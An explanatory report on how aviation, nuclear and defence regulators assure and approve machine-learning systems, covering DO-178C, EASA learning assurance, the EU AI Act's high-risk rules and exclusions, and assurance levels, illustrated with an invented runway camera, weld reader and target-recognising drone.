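# Safety and assurance requirements for AI in aviation, nuclear energy and defence, and trustworthiness as a condition of market access

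## How dangerous sectors approve machines, and why learned software is a problem

Aviation, nuclear energy and defence all depend on machines whose failure can kill people, and all three require whoever makes or operates such a machine to show that it is safe enough before anyone relies on it. An ordinary software company can release a product and fix faults as they appear, but the maker of a flight-control computer must produce its evidence first and will not get approval without it, however good the product is. AI must meet the same standard. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

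### Who decides, and about what

In civil aviation, a public authority examines the product. EASA does this in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, and an airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the authority has certified the design. Nuclear regulators work through the operator. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, licenses the company that runs a plant and holds that company, the dutyholder, responsible for safety on the site, including the safety of software it buys. A firm selling an AI tool must therefore convince the operator, who must be ready to convince the regulator. In defence, the ministry pays for the system, its forces use it, and often a branch of the same ministry rules on its safety, as the Military Aviation Authority does within Britain's Ministry of Defence. A ministry can weigh a safety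 risk against the military risk of going without the system, which is outside a civil authority's role.

Three invented systems, one from each sector, will make these differences concrete.

The runway camera helps a pilot to land. A neural network finds the corners of the runway in each image, conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. The example resembles a real system, Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which EASA used as a worked example in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Daedalean's system has a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor and works only in daylight and good visibility.

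The weld reader examines radiographs (X-ray or gamma-ray images) of pipe welds at a nuclear plant. It marks places that look like cracks or other defects, and a qualified inspector judges them. The main danger is that it fails to mark a real crack.

The target-recognising drone is a small military aircraft with a camera and a network that sorts objects on the ground into classes such as tank, lorry and ambulance. It sends likely targets to a human operator, and a wrong label may lead that operator to fire on civilians.

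The people behind each system need assurance, meaning justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that the system meets its requirements and is acceptably safe. Certification is a narrower term for an authority's formal finding that a product or organisation meets the applicable requirements. A safety case presents the evidence as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators and much of the defence sector use safety cases, while civil aviation relies more on compliance with detailed standards.

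Trustworthiness, the loosest of these terms, here means the properties that justify relying on a system, such as safety, reliability, robustness, security, transparency and human control. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system that lacks these properties. Lists of the properties vary. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) adopts seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group, including privacy, fairness and environmental well-being. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023), from the French research organisation CEA, divides such properties by who asks for them. Users want fairness and explanations they can follow, while engineers want properties that allow them to qualify the system, such as reliability, robustness and traceability. Terrier judges that the engineers' list predominates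 in the approval process for mission-critical systems.

A certified system can still be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had a valid certificate when a flight-control function that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. With AI, the more common problem is that a system may be safe but no one can show it. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway-image data sets, cites several research projects as demonstrations that landing by vision alone is technically feasible, but approval requires much more than feasibility. For large transport aircraft, aviation aims at no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*). A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which no flight-test programme can reach, so authorities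 also want to know how the engineers built the system.

### How engineers assure conventional critical software

Developers usually get airborne software approved by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and that is called ED-12C in Europe. Its core is a chain of documents. Engineers write down what the aircraft needs from the system, turn that into high-level requirements for the software, and refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from without further information.

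Suppose a landing display must warn the pilot within one second when its radio guidance fails. Under a high-level requirement, the software must raise a warning flag when the receiver reports an invalid signal. Under a low-level requirement, which a dozen lines of code can implement, the software must read the receiver's status ten times a second and raise the flag after five invalid readings in a row. That takes half a second and leaves another half second for the display.

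A reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it, or a line of code back to the requirement it serves. According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), traceability under the current standard lets engineers justify each line of embedded code by a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements matters as much as tracing requirements to code, because a line that serves no requirement may do something that nobody asked for.

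Testers also derive their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. If a branch never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there, and the engineers have to find out which. The standard requires more of this work when a failure would be more serious. Terrier describes nuclear power and the railways as taking a similar approach, with well-defined standards and increasing use of formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a given property.

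None of this proves that the requirements were right. The function that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, for example, did largely what its designers had specified. But the method gives the reviewer something definite to check, and somewhere to look for the cause when something goes wrong.

### Where learned software breaks the chain

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect examples, such as images in which people have marked a runway's corners. A training program, rather than a person, then sets the weights, adjusting them little by little to reduce the gap between the network's output and the marked answers. The resulting network may work very well, but it gives a reviewer little to assess under DO-178C.

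The first problem is the specification. A team can require the runway camera to locate each corner to within two pixels, but it cannot specify how pixel values add up to a runway corner on worn concrete in low sun. If it could, it would hardly need machine learning. Example images therefore supply part of the specification, so checking the images against that specification is partly circular. If a weld reader's developers had no radiographs of a rare kind of crack, the system can pass every test drawn from the same collection without being tested on that crack.

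Some networks avoid this difficulty. Terrier gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers have a mathematical definition of its correct behaviour and can in principle check a network against it, although the number of cases to check becomes enormous. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs too much computing, but the old algorithm can still supply a reference answer. The runway camera, the weld reader and the drone all interpret images, a task for which nobody has a reference algorithm.

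Learned software also fails on traceability. The final stage of the runway model that Valentin and colleagues trained has only about 1,500 weights, 384 for each of the four corners. Each weight has an exact value, but no reviewer could name the requirement that called for it. The researchers deliberately kept this stage small so that a far larger network before it does nearly all the work, and that network's weights can't be traced to requirements either. Without traceability, reviewers lose their means of catching unwanted functions, because a behaviour that nobody asked for is spread across weights that also do useful work rather than contained in a stray line of code. Engineers are getting better at inspecting networks, but Valentin and colleagues concede that a full account of how a deep network reaches each decision is not yet possible.

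Full test coverage is too easy to achieve with a neural network, so measuring it no longer reveals gaps in the testing. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, and it can take thousands of tests to visit them all. A typical network carries out the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

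A failed test also means something different for learned software. If the warning flag from the earlier example comes up late, the program has a defect, and a programmer can find the line and repair it. If the weld reader misses one crack, it may still meet its requirement, because the requirement has to be a rate, such as the percentage of cracks above a certain size that it finds. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a coming aviation standard, accordingly treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. Repair also differs, because developers usually correct a network by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on images it previously handled correctly.

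People often call such systems non-deterministic, which causes confusion. Developers of the systems that aviation authorities are now considering freeze the weights before approval. A frozen network that receives the same image twice on the same equipment should give the same answer twice, apart from small differences in arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The uncertainty is in how the network will respond to an image that nobody tested. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is right to quote a report by EASA and Daedalean that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", but its claim that repeating a test cannot verify a system whose output is non-deterministic by design goes too far for these systems.

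That image may differ very little from one that caused no trouble. From several kilometres out, a runway can be less than ten pixels wide, and Valentin and colleagues report that errors of more than two pixels may shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres. Fog, glare or a slightly defocused lens could be enough to cause such an error. The experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) took 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training and degraded them with fog, noise, altered brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a monitor that checks only whether the aircraft is within its approved conditions cannot detect the degradation. The drone faces a harder problem, because an enemy will look for paint or netting that makes the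 software classify a tank as a lorry.

A large, varied test set helps with these problems but does not solve them. A network may have learned to rely on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer in the collected data, such as the colour tone of one simulator, and it will score well as long as the same correlation holds in the test images. Valentin and colleagues note that under DO-178C, testing alone is not sufficient proof even for conventional code.

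A pilot's or weld inspector's judgement cannot be traced to written requirements either, and both qualify through training, examinations and experience. But examiners have long experience of how people go wrong, and different people make different mistakes. If an airline installs one network in three hundred aircraft, all of them have the same blind spots. The comparison with people therefore justifies looking for other kinds of evidence about learned software, but not going without evidence.

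SAE International, an engineering society based in the United States, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019. In 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, which SAE International issued as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* and EUROCAE as *ER-022*. The committee had reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems to see whether they fit the way people develop machine learning. EUROCAE described the result as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". In a 2025 presentation, the committee compared conventional engineering with machine learning. Conventional engineers work from requirements and models, they design software that other people can read and audit, and the source code traces back to functions. In machine learning, data drive the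 design, people cannot directly understand the result, and a machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to any functional need.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, conclude more mildly that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. That is the better reading, since DO-178C still governs the conventional software around the network, which makes up most of the runway camera system. EASA considers its main aircraft certification requirements still valid for AI, provided that industry and authorities work out additional ways to show compliance. Applicants do not yet have an agreed way to show that they meet those requirements.

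EASA's proposed remedy is learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that the data, the training and the trained model meet their requirements. The joint committee is turning similar ideas into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Until it is published, applicants negotiate with the authority on each project over what evidence is acceptable.

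The statement of concerns covers only aviation, but its reasoning is not specific to aircraft. Terrier applies the same argument to safety-critical industries in general, including nuclear power, and calls trust "a potential showstopper" for the deployment of AI. Suppliers and officials often go further and say that trustworthiness is a condition of entering these markets, so that a supplier who cannot demonstrate it cannot sell. That claim needs testing, because trustworthiness may instead be one merit among several that a buyer can trade against price, speed and performance.

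## Find out which law applies and who must approve

Whether the law keeps an untrustworthy system off the market depends less on the technology than on who will use it, where and for what. A project team can find out before it trains anything, by working through four questions:

1. Is the use civil or military?
2. Will the AI be part of a regulated product, or will a regulated organisation use it as a tool?
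3. In which countries will customers buy or use it?
4. Whose signature allows it into use?

The first question is whether the use is military, because military use can exempt a system from most civil law. The answer depends on the use, not the maker. A company that sells drones is in a defence market when the buyer is an army and in a civil market when the buyers are farmers, whether it is a civil firm or an arms company.

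The runway camera becomes part of an aircraft, so the authority that certifies the aircraft examines it as part of the design. The weld reader is a tool that does not become part of the plant, and the dutyholder answers for the decisions its staff make with it. Aviation also uses tools like this, such as software that helps maintenance firms find damage in photographs of engine blades. EASA recommends a way to decide which of them need qualification, a formal check that a tool is fit for its job. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If staff rely on the output in a safety-related task without verifying it, the tool needs qualification to a level that fits the risk.

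The same reasoning is useful for the weld reader, although EASA's filter has no legal force in a nuclear plant. If inspectors look only at the places the software marked, they cannot catch a crack it missed, and nobody has verified the output that matters most. They have a fair chance of catching one if they read every radiograph in full before seeing the marks.

The law that applies depends on where the system is sold or used. A Californian company that sells an AI system in France has to meet EU law, just as a French company does. Approval in one country does not automatically count in another, though aviation authorities have agreements that let each build on the other's findings. The approval may come from an authority, an operator, a ministry or the supplier itself.

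### How EU product law makes conformity a condition of sale

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, although many of its duties do not apply yet. It follows the pattern of EU laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators set essential requirements, and standards bodies write detailed standards for meeting them. The manufacturer prepares technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment, alone or with a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and may sell the product in every member state. Selling without these steps is unlawful, and the authorities can order the product off the market.

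Market access here covers both "placing on the market", the first supply of a system in the EU, and "putting into service", its supply for first use or the maker's own use. The Act controls both, so a company that builds a system for itself is not exempt just because it never sells it.

Only high-risk AI systems have to go through all this, and a system can fall into that category in two ways. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the first requires that the AI be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that this law require a third party to assess the product's conformity. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes parts of critical infrastructure.

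Much depends on whether a component counts as a "safety component". It does if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Commission gives the example of software that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. Software that just schedules the heating is not, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps both tests. It adds that software with no safety role, such as software used solely for convenience or efficiency, qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

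The requirements themselves are in Chapter III, Section 2. They fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name:

- Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues through the system's whole life.
- Under Article 10, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
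- Technical documentation must exist before sale and must contain enough for an authority to judge compliance (Article 11).
- The system must log events automatically while it runs (Article 12).
- It must come with instructions that explain its capabilities and limits to the user (Article 13).
- People must be able to oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the habit of accepting its output, and overriding or stopping it (Article 14).
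- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of these articles specifies a failure rate. "Appropriate" accuracy for a runway camera could mean almost anything until somebody sets a figure, whereas aviation already has a numerical target for catastrophic failures. The Act is fairly specific about the kinds of evidence a provider must hold, but it leaves the amount to standards and to the provider's own judgement of risk.

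The AI Act also leaves much of the checking to the provider. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system and signs its own declaration. Among these uses, the Act involves notified bodies only for biometric systems. For products such as lifts, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product law already prescribes. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessor merely because a product contains high-risk AI. So conformity can be a legal condition of sale even when nobody outside the company has reviewed the evidence beforehand. This is a much weaker check than certification by EASA or the FAA, and people who cite the Act as proof that Europe admits only trustworthy AI tend to overlook the difference.

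### The dates after the 2026 amendments

As of December 2026, no supplier has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. Standards bodies did not finish the standards in time and member states were late in setting up their authorities, and the European Union gave both delays as reasons for postponing the requirements. *AI Act* (2025), a short guide from European Parliament Research updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

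If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Relying heavily on this exemption is risky for a supplier of learned software, because a new version with a retrained network may count as a changed design. Even with the exemption, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

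### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it. The EU's main aviation safety law also excludes aircraft on military service. The ministry that buys the target-recognising drone must therefore approve it, under its own directives and the terms of the contract.

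The word "exclusively" limits the exemption for military systems. If the maker also offers the same recognition software to a mining company or a police force, it has put a system with a non-military purpose on the market, and the Act covers that system. The Act still does not apply when the armed forces use the software for defence. Even where the Act applies, it may require little, because not every system it covers is high-risk.

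EU aviation law generally excludes military aircraft and aircraft used for police, firefighting and search-and-rescue work. The AI Act has no exemption for these civilian uses, so a fire service's drone that looks for people near a wildfire can fall under the AI Act but outside EU aviation safety law. A company that hopes to sell to both military and civilian customers should decide early whether to keep two versions with separate evidence, because it cannot easily recreate civil documentation years later.

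### Why the Act reaches aviation indirectly

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Products under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products under the laws in Section B, which include aviation law, only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Union describes these systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject to that Regulation". In 2026 it moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that the protection for machinery has moved to another law, since the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

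For aircraft, the connection is Article 108, which amends the aviation Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, from which EASA and the EU's aviation safety rules derive their authority. The European Union's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2024) requires the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act into account when it adopts rules on AI systems that are safety components.

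Article 108 places a duty on the Commission, so a supplier cannot breach it. Suppliers meet the requirements later, in whatever form the Commission and EASA give them, and EASA has already proposed detailed specifications for them. The European Union wanted the change to take effect "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms" in aviation. This is sensible because EASA already examines the whole aircraft, and a second body assessing the same camera under a different law could reach a different conclusion.

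The Digital Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. The articles of the AI Act that amend other laws have applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission therefore has to consider the high-risk requirements when it writes new aviation rules, without waiting until 2028.

It is unclear what "taken into account" requires of the Commission. It could copy the requirements almost word for word, or decide that existing aviation rules already cover matters such as cybersecurity and change very little. The Annex I entry for the Basic Regulation concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment. An airliner with a crew does not clearly fall under that entry, so the runway camera may not be a high-risk AI system in the strict sense. This makes little practical difference to the applicant, because Article 108 refers to safety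 components whether or not they are high-risk. The runway camera is a safety component on any sensible reading, since a wrong position on the display could cause a pilot to fly into the ground.

Until the new specifications exist, EASA can approve the camera by certifying its design against the current aircraft requirements. It can set special conditions for any feature those requirements do not cover.

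### Where nuclear plants stand

It is harder to tell how Annex III applies to the nuclear industry. The European Union's list of high-risk uses there includes AI safety components for running critical digital networks, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Nuclear plants supply electricity, so read alone, this wording suggests that the Act covers AI in their safety systems.

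The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a directive on the resilience of critical entities (European Union, 2022). A recital in the directive's explanatory preamble says that electricity generation can include the "electricity transmission parts of nuclear power plants" but not the "specifically nuclear elements", which other treaties and laws cover. On this basis, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) conclude that AI safety components in nuclear energy production are not high-risk under the infrastructure heading, but that those in a nuclear plant's electricity components could be.

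That conclusion is probably right for anything close to the reactor, but its support is weak. It depends on how officials interpret the preamble of one law for the purposes of another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

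The line between nuclear and electrical parts is also uncertain. A weld in the reactor's coolant pipework is clearly nuclear, and a transformer in the switchyard is electrical. A steam pipe that feeds the turbine is harder to classify, because it is there to generate electricity but a break in it can disturb the cooling of the reactor. The directive's wording seems to exclude the pipe because it is not a transmission part, but the Commission's looser phrase "electricity components" might include it.

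If the supplier also offers the weld reader to a gas-fired power station, the nuclear exception no longer applies and the Commission's examples conflict. The draft's list of safety functions includes finding worn parts that need maintenance, where neglect could directly lead to harm, which fits the weld reader well. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for companies, excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they only detect problems and cannot act on them. The weld reader also only detects problems. The draft also dates from May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus. For infrastructure, it counts only systems that perform a direct protective function, whereas the amended Act expressly covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A missed crack in a high-pressure steam pipe could kill someone nearby, so a cautious supplier would treat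 the weld reader as high-risk in that market until the Commission settles the question.

Under another of the Commission's conditions, AI in infrastructure is high-risk only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical entity. The customer need not reveal whether it has that status, so a supplier may be unable to work out whether its own product is high-risk. The Commission suggests that the supplier build to the high-risk requirements anyway, or let the customer demand compliance in the contract without giving a reason.

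The relevant law for the weld reader in a nuclear plant is national licensing law, within the framework of the Euratom Treaty, the EU's separate treaty on nuclear energy. The operator must justify to the national regulator what it relies on for safety. The software can be sold lawfully, but it is unlawful to use it to decide that a safety-related weld is sound without a justification that meets the regulator's requirements.

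### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal AI statute and no equivalent of the EU's high-risk category, but aircraft still need approval under aviation law. Federal law prohibits operating a civil aircraft without a valid airworthiness certificate, which depends on an approved design. A company that wants to add a runway camera to an existing aircraft type needs FAA approval, usually a supplemental type certificate. If the ordinary rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA, like EASA, can write special conditions for the design.

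The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, licenses the operators of nuclear plants. In June 2023 it began checking whether its own rules could cope with AI. Its staff went through the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and in October 2024 they reported that the framework was generally sufficient, with some places where clarification would help. This is a finding that the rules have room for AI. It gives no reason to think that a particular AI system could satisfy them. (The NRC's web page now calls the technology "super intelligence", which is worth knowing before searching its site for guidance on artificial intelligence.)

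An American operator can make many changes to a plant without the NRC's permission if a documented evaluation shows that they stay within set limits. But if the weld reader replaced an inspection method that the regulations prescribe, the operator would normally have to ask the NRC to authorise the alternative.

Britain has no general AI statute either. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government left existing regulators to apply them. In its April 2024 reply, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) described its regime as goal-setting and technology-neutral. ONR concentrates on the outcome, while the dutyholder chooses the means and must justify them. ONR says this supports innovation, and it does spare dutyholders from rules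 written for older technology. But the supplier of a weld reader has no official list of AI requirements to work through, and may learn what evidence is enough only when the operator and the inspectors discuss the case.

British civil aviation relies more on detailed rules, many of which Britain kept when it left the EU's aviation system at the end of 2020. Britain's version of the Basic Regulation predates Article 108 of the AI Act, so that article does not bring the Act's requirements into British law. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) decides for itself whether to approve a design, even where EASA has already approved it.

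In all three jurisdictions, older laws on aircraft and nuclear sites already bar people from relying on an unapproved system where safety is at stake. These laws apply independently of the AI Act, so the absence of an AI statute makes less difference than one might expect.

### The three systems compared

| System and place | Main law | Who approves | Effect of having no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
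| Runway camera, EU | Basic Regulation and the rules under it; AI Act only through those rules | EASA | Airlines may not fly with it installed |
| Runway camera, US | Federal aviation law | FAA | Airlines may not fly with it installed |
| Runway camera, UK | Britain's own version of the Basic Regulation | CAA | Airlines may not fly with it installed |
| Weld reader, EU nuclear plant | National nuclear law within the Euratom framework; AI Act probably not | Dutyholder, under the national regulator's supervision | Sale is lawful; reliance on it for safety is not |
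| Weld reader, US nuclear plant | Federal nuclear law and the plant's licence | Dutyholder; also the NRC for some changes and alternative inspection methods | Sale is lawful; reliance on it for safety is not |
| Weld reader, UK nuclear plant | Nuclear site licensing law | Dutyholder, under ONR's supervision | Sale is lawful; reliance on it for safety is not |
| Drone, EU member state | National defence rules and the contract; AI Act excluded if the purpose is exclusively military | Ministry or armed forces | Forces may not field it; the ministry may still buy prototypes |
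| Drone, US | Pentagon directives and the contract | Pentagon and the service concerned | Forces may not field it, unless senior officials grant an exception |
| Drone, UK | Defence regulations and the contract | Ministry of Defence, including its Military Aviation Authority | Forces may not field it, unless the ministry accepts the risk |

The law seldom forbids the sale of an unapproved product. A company may sell an uncertified camera to an aircraft maker for development, or a weld reader to a nuclear operator for a trial alongside human inspectors. A supplier can therefore earn money for years before anyone approves its product, but it cannot sell the product for the use that makes it valuable. Buyers often make approval a contractual condition of acceptance or payment. If EASA or ONR then refuses approval, the supplier loses the sale even though no law prohibited it.

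## Set the level of assurance from the consequences of failure

Once a project team knows whose approval it needs, it has to find out how much evidence is enough. Authorities don't have time to examine a cabin reading light as closely as a flight-control computer, so all three sectors require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Their methods differ, and the same independent check can reduce the evidence required in one sector and make no difference in another.

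### Failure conditions and assurance levels in aviation

Aviation engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, and for each one they ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong in each phase of flight. The answers, called failure conditions, describe effects on the aircraft and the people in it. The cause doesn't matter at this stage, so misleading guidance during the approach is the same failure condition whether it comes from a neural network or a cracked lens.

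The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large transport aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits how often each may occur. The last column below adds the matching design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously software or hardware must be developed.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
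| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A limit of 10⁻⁵ means about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. The limits are orders of magnitude, and for a hazardous or catastrophic condition the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. Whatever the calculated probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition unless that failure is so implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen.

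American guidance for the lightest single-engined aeroplanes has accepted a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and development assurance level (DAL) C for a catastrophic failure condition, so the same equipment can need far less evidence in a four-seater than in an airliner.

Probabilities suit parts that wear out, such as valves and sensors, because engineers have records of how often they fail. Software faults, however, are present from the start. As EASA explains, safety engineers therefore calculate probabilities for the hardware and the incoming signals but not for the software, where they rely on the development assurance level (DAL) to keep errors rare enough. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. At level C, testers must show that their tests ran every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can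 change the outcome on its own.

A neural network needs a numerical target as well as a DAL, because its requirements allow a certain rate of error. EASA therefore adds performance measures and sources of uncertainty to the safety assessment. It is a separate question whether anyone can demonstrate error rates as low as those in the table.

### Classifying the runway camera

Suppose an airliner uses the runway camera in clear daylight. If the display goes blank, the pilot looks out of the window or breaks off the approach. This adds a little work and is probably a minor failure condition. A display that shows the aircraft on the correct path when it is too low is worse, but the pilot can still see the runway and should notice the conflict in time. A team could reasonably call this condition major. The worst condition that the network can cause determines its assurance level, so the level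 here is DAL C.

Now suppose the airline wants to use the camera in cloud, down to 60 metres above the ground. Above that height the pilot can see nothing outside to compare with the display, and an undetected error could cause the aircraft to hit a hillside. The failure condition is now catastrophic, so the network needs DAL A even though the software is unchanged. The design also breaks the single-failure rule, because one misaligned camera could cause the crash.

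EASA would currently reject this version. It accepts a machine-learning constituent, meaning the trained model and the data processing around it, only if no part of it requires DAL A or B. EASA does not yet have agreed ways to meet its hardest objectives at those levels. The draft industry standard also goes no higher than DAL C. EASA accepts models trained on unlabelled examples only up to DAL D.

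An independent check would satisfy the single-failure rule, but the network would still need DAL A. Conventional software could compare the camera's position estimate with radio guidance from the ground and blank the display when the two disagree, so that a crash would require two failures. With conventional equipment, engineers who can show that two items are independent may develop one of them to a lower DAL, but EASA does not allow that reduction inside a machine-learning constituent. The airline could instead make the radio guidance the pilot's main reference and keep the camera as an extra. The camera's failures would then matter much less, but the camera would also be much less useful.

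EASA may relax the rule that the consequences of failure set the level of assurance. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the agency's latest draft guidance, a system that makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one step. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic conditions. The change would address a fair complaint that grading a system by its failures alone gives it no credit for the accidents it prevents.

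### EASA's AI levels measure something else

EASA also gives each AI system an AI level, which is easy to mistake for a grade of danger. It describes how machine and human divide the work:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** the AI helps a person, either by improving the information they see (1A) or by supporting their choice of action (1B).
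- **Level 2:** the AI can select and carry out actions while a person watches and can override any of them. At 2A the person keeps full authority, and at 2B the AI takes some decisions itself.
- **Level 3:** the AI has full authority. A person steps in only when alerted (3A) or is not involved at all (3B).

The runway camera is at Level 1A in both sunshine and cloud, although its DAL rises from C to A. EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality. One of its examples is a system that listens to air traffic control and suggests a radio frequency to the pilot. In one version the pilot tunes the radio by hand, and in another the pilot accepts the suggestion and the system sends the frequency to the radio. Both are Level 1B because the pilot decides, but EASA expects a different level of assessment for each.

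The AI level still matters because, together with the DAL, it determines which of the many objectives in EASA's guidance apply. A system that shares decisions with a pilot has to meet additional objectives, such as keeping a shared picture of the situation. If a system has several functions, the highest AI level among them applies, and if in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the proposed rules, EASA describes authority as the basis for classifying AI systems and safety impact as an additional criterion. Safety impact can still matter more than authority for an applicant. A Level 1A display at DAL A is out of reach today, while EASA's present guidance allows for a Level 2 system at DAL C. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3. The binding rules will take longer.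 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal must still apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

### Nuclear categories and the four-region chart

Nuclear engineers grade functions first, then classify equipment according to the functions it performs. Under IEC 61226, an international standard for instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, a function belongs to category A if it plays a principal part in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences, as automatic reactor shutdown does. Category B functions support those in category A, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. Equipment falls into class 1, 2 or 3, and class 1 has the strictest design rules.

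The weld reader fits this scheme badly, because it performs no function while the reactor runs. Its importance comes from the weld and from how far the plant relies on the inspection. A better starting point is CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators. It sorts AI systems by the significance of a failure and by the AI's autonomy:

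| | AI informs a human decision | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3 | Region 4 |
| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region 1 | Region 2 |

In region 3, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. The regulators still want this verification to be robust, because an undetected error could do serious harm. In region 4, people may not be able to verify the output in a reasonable time, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failure. The chart does not quantify risk, and the paper is not official guidance in any of the three countries.

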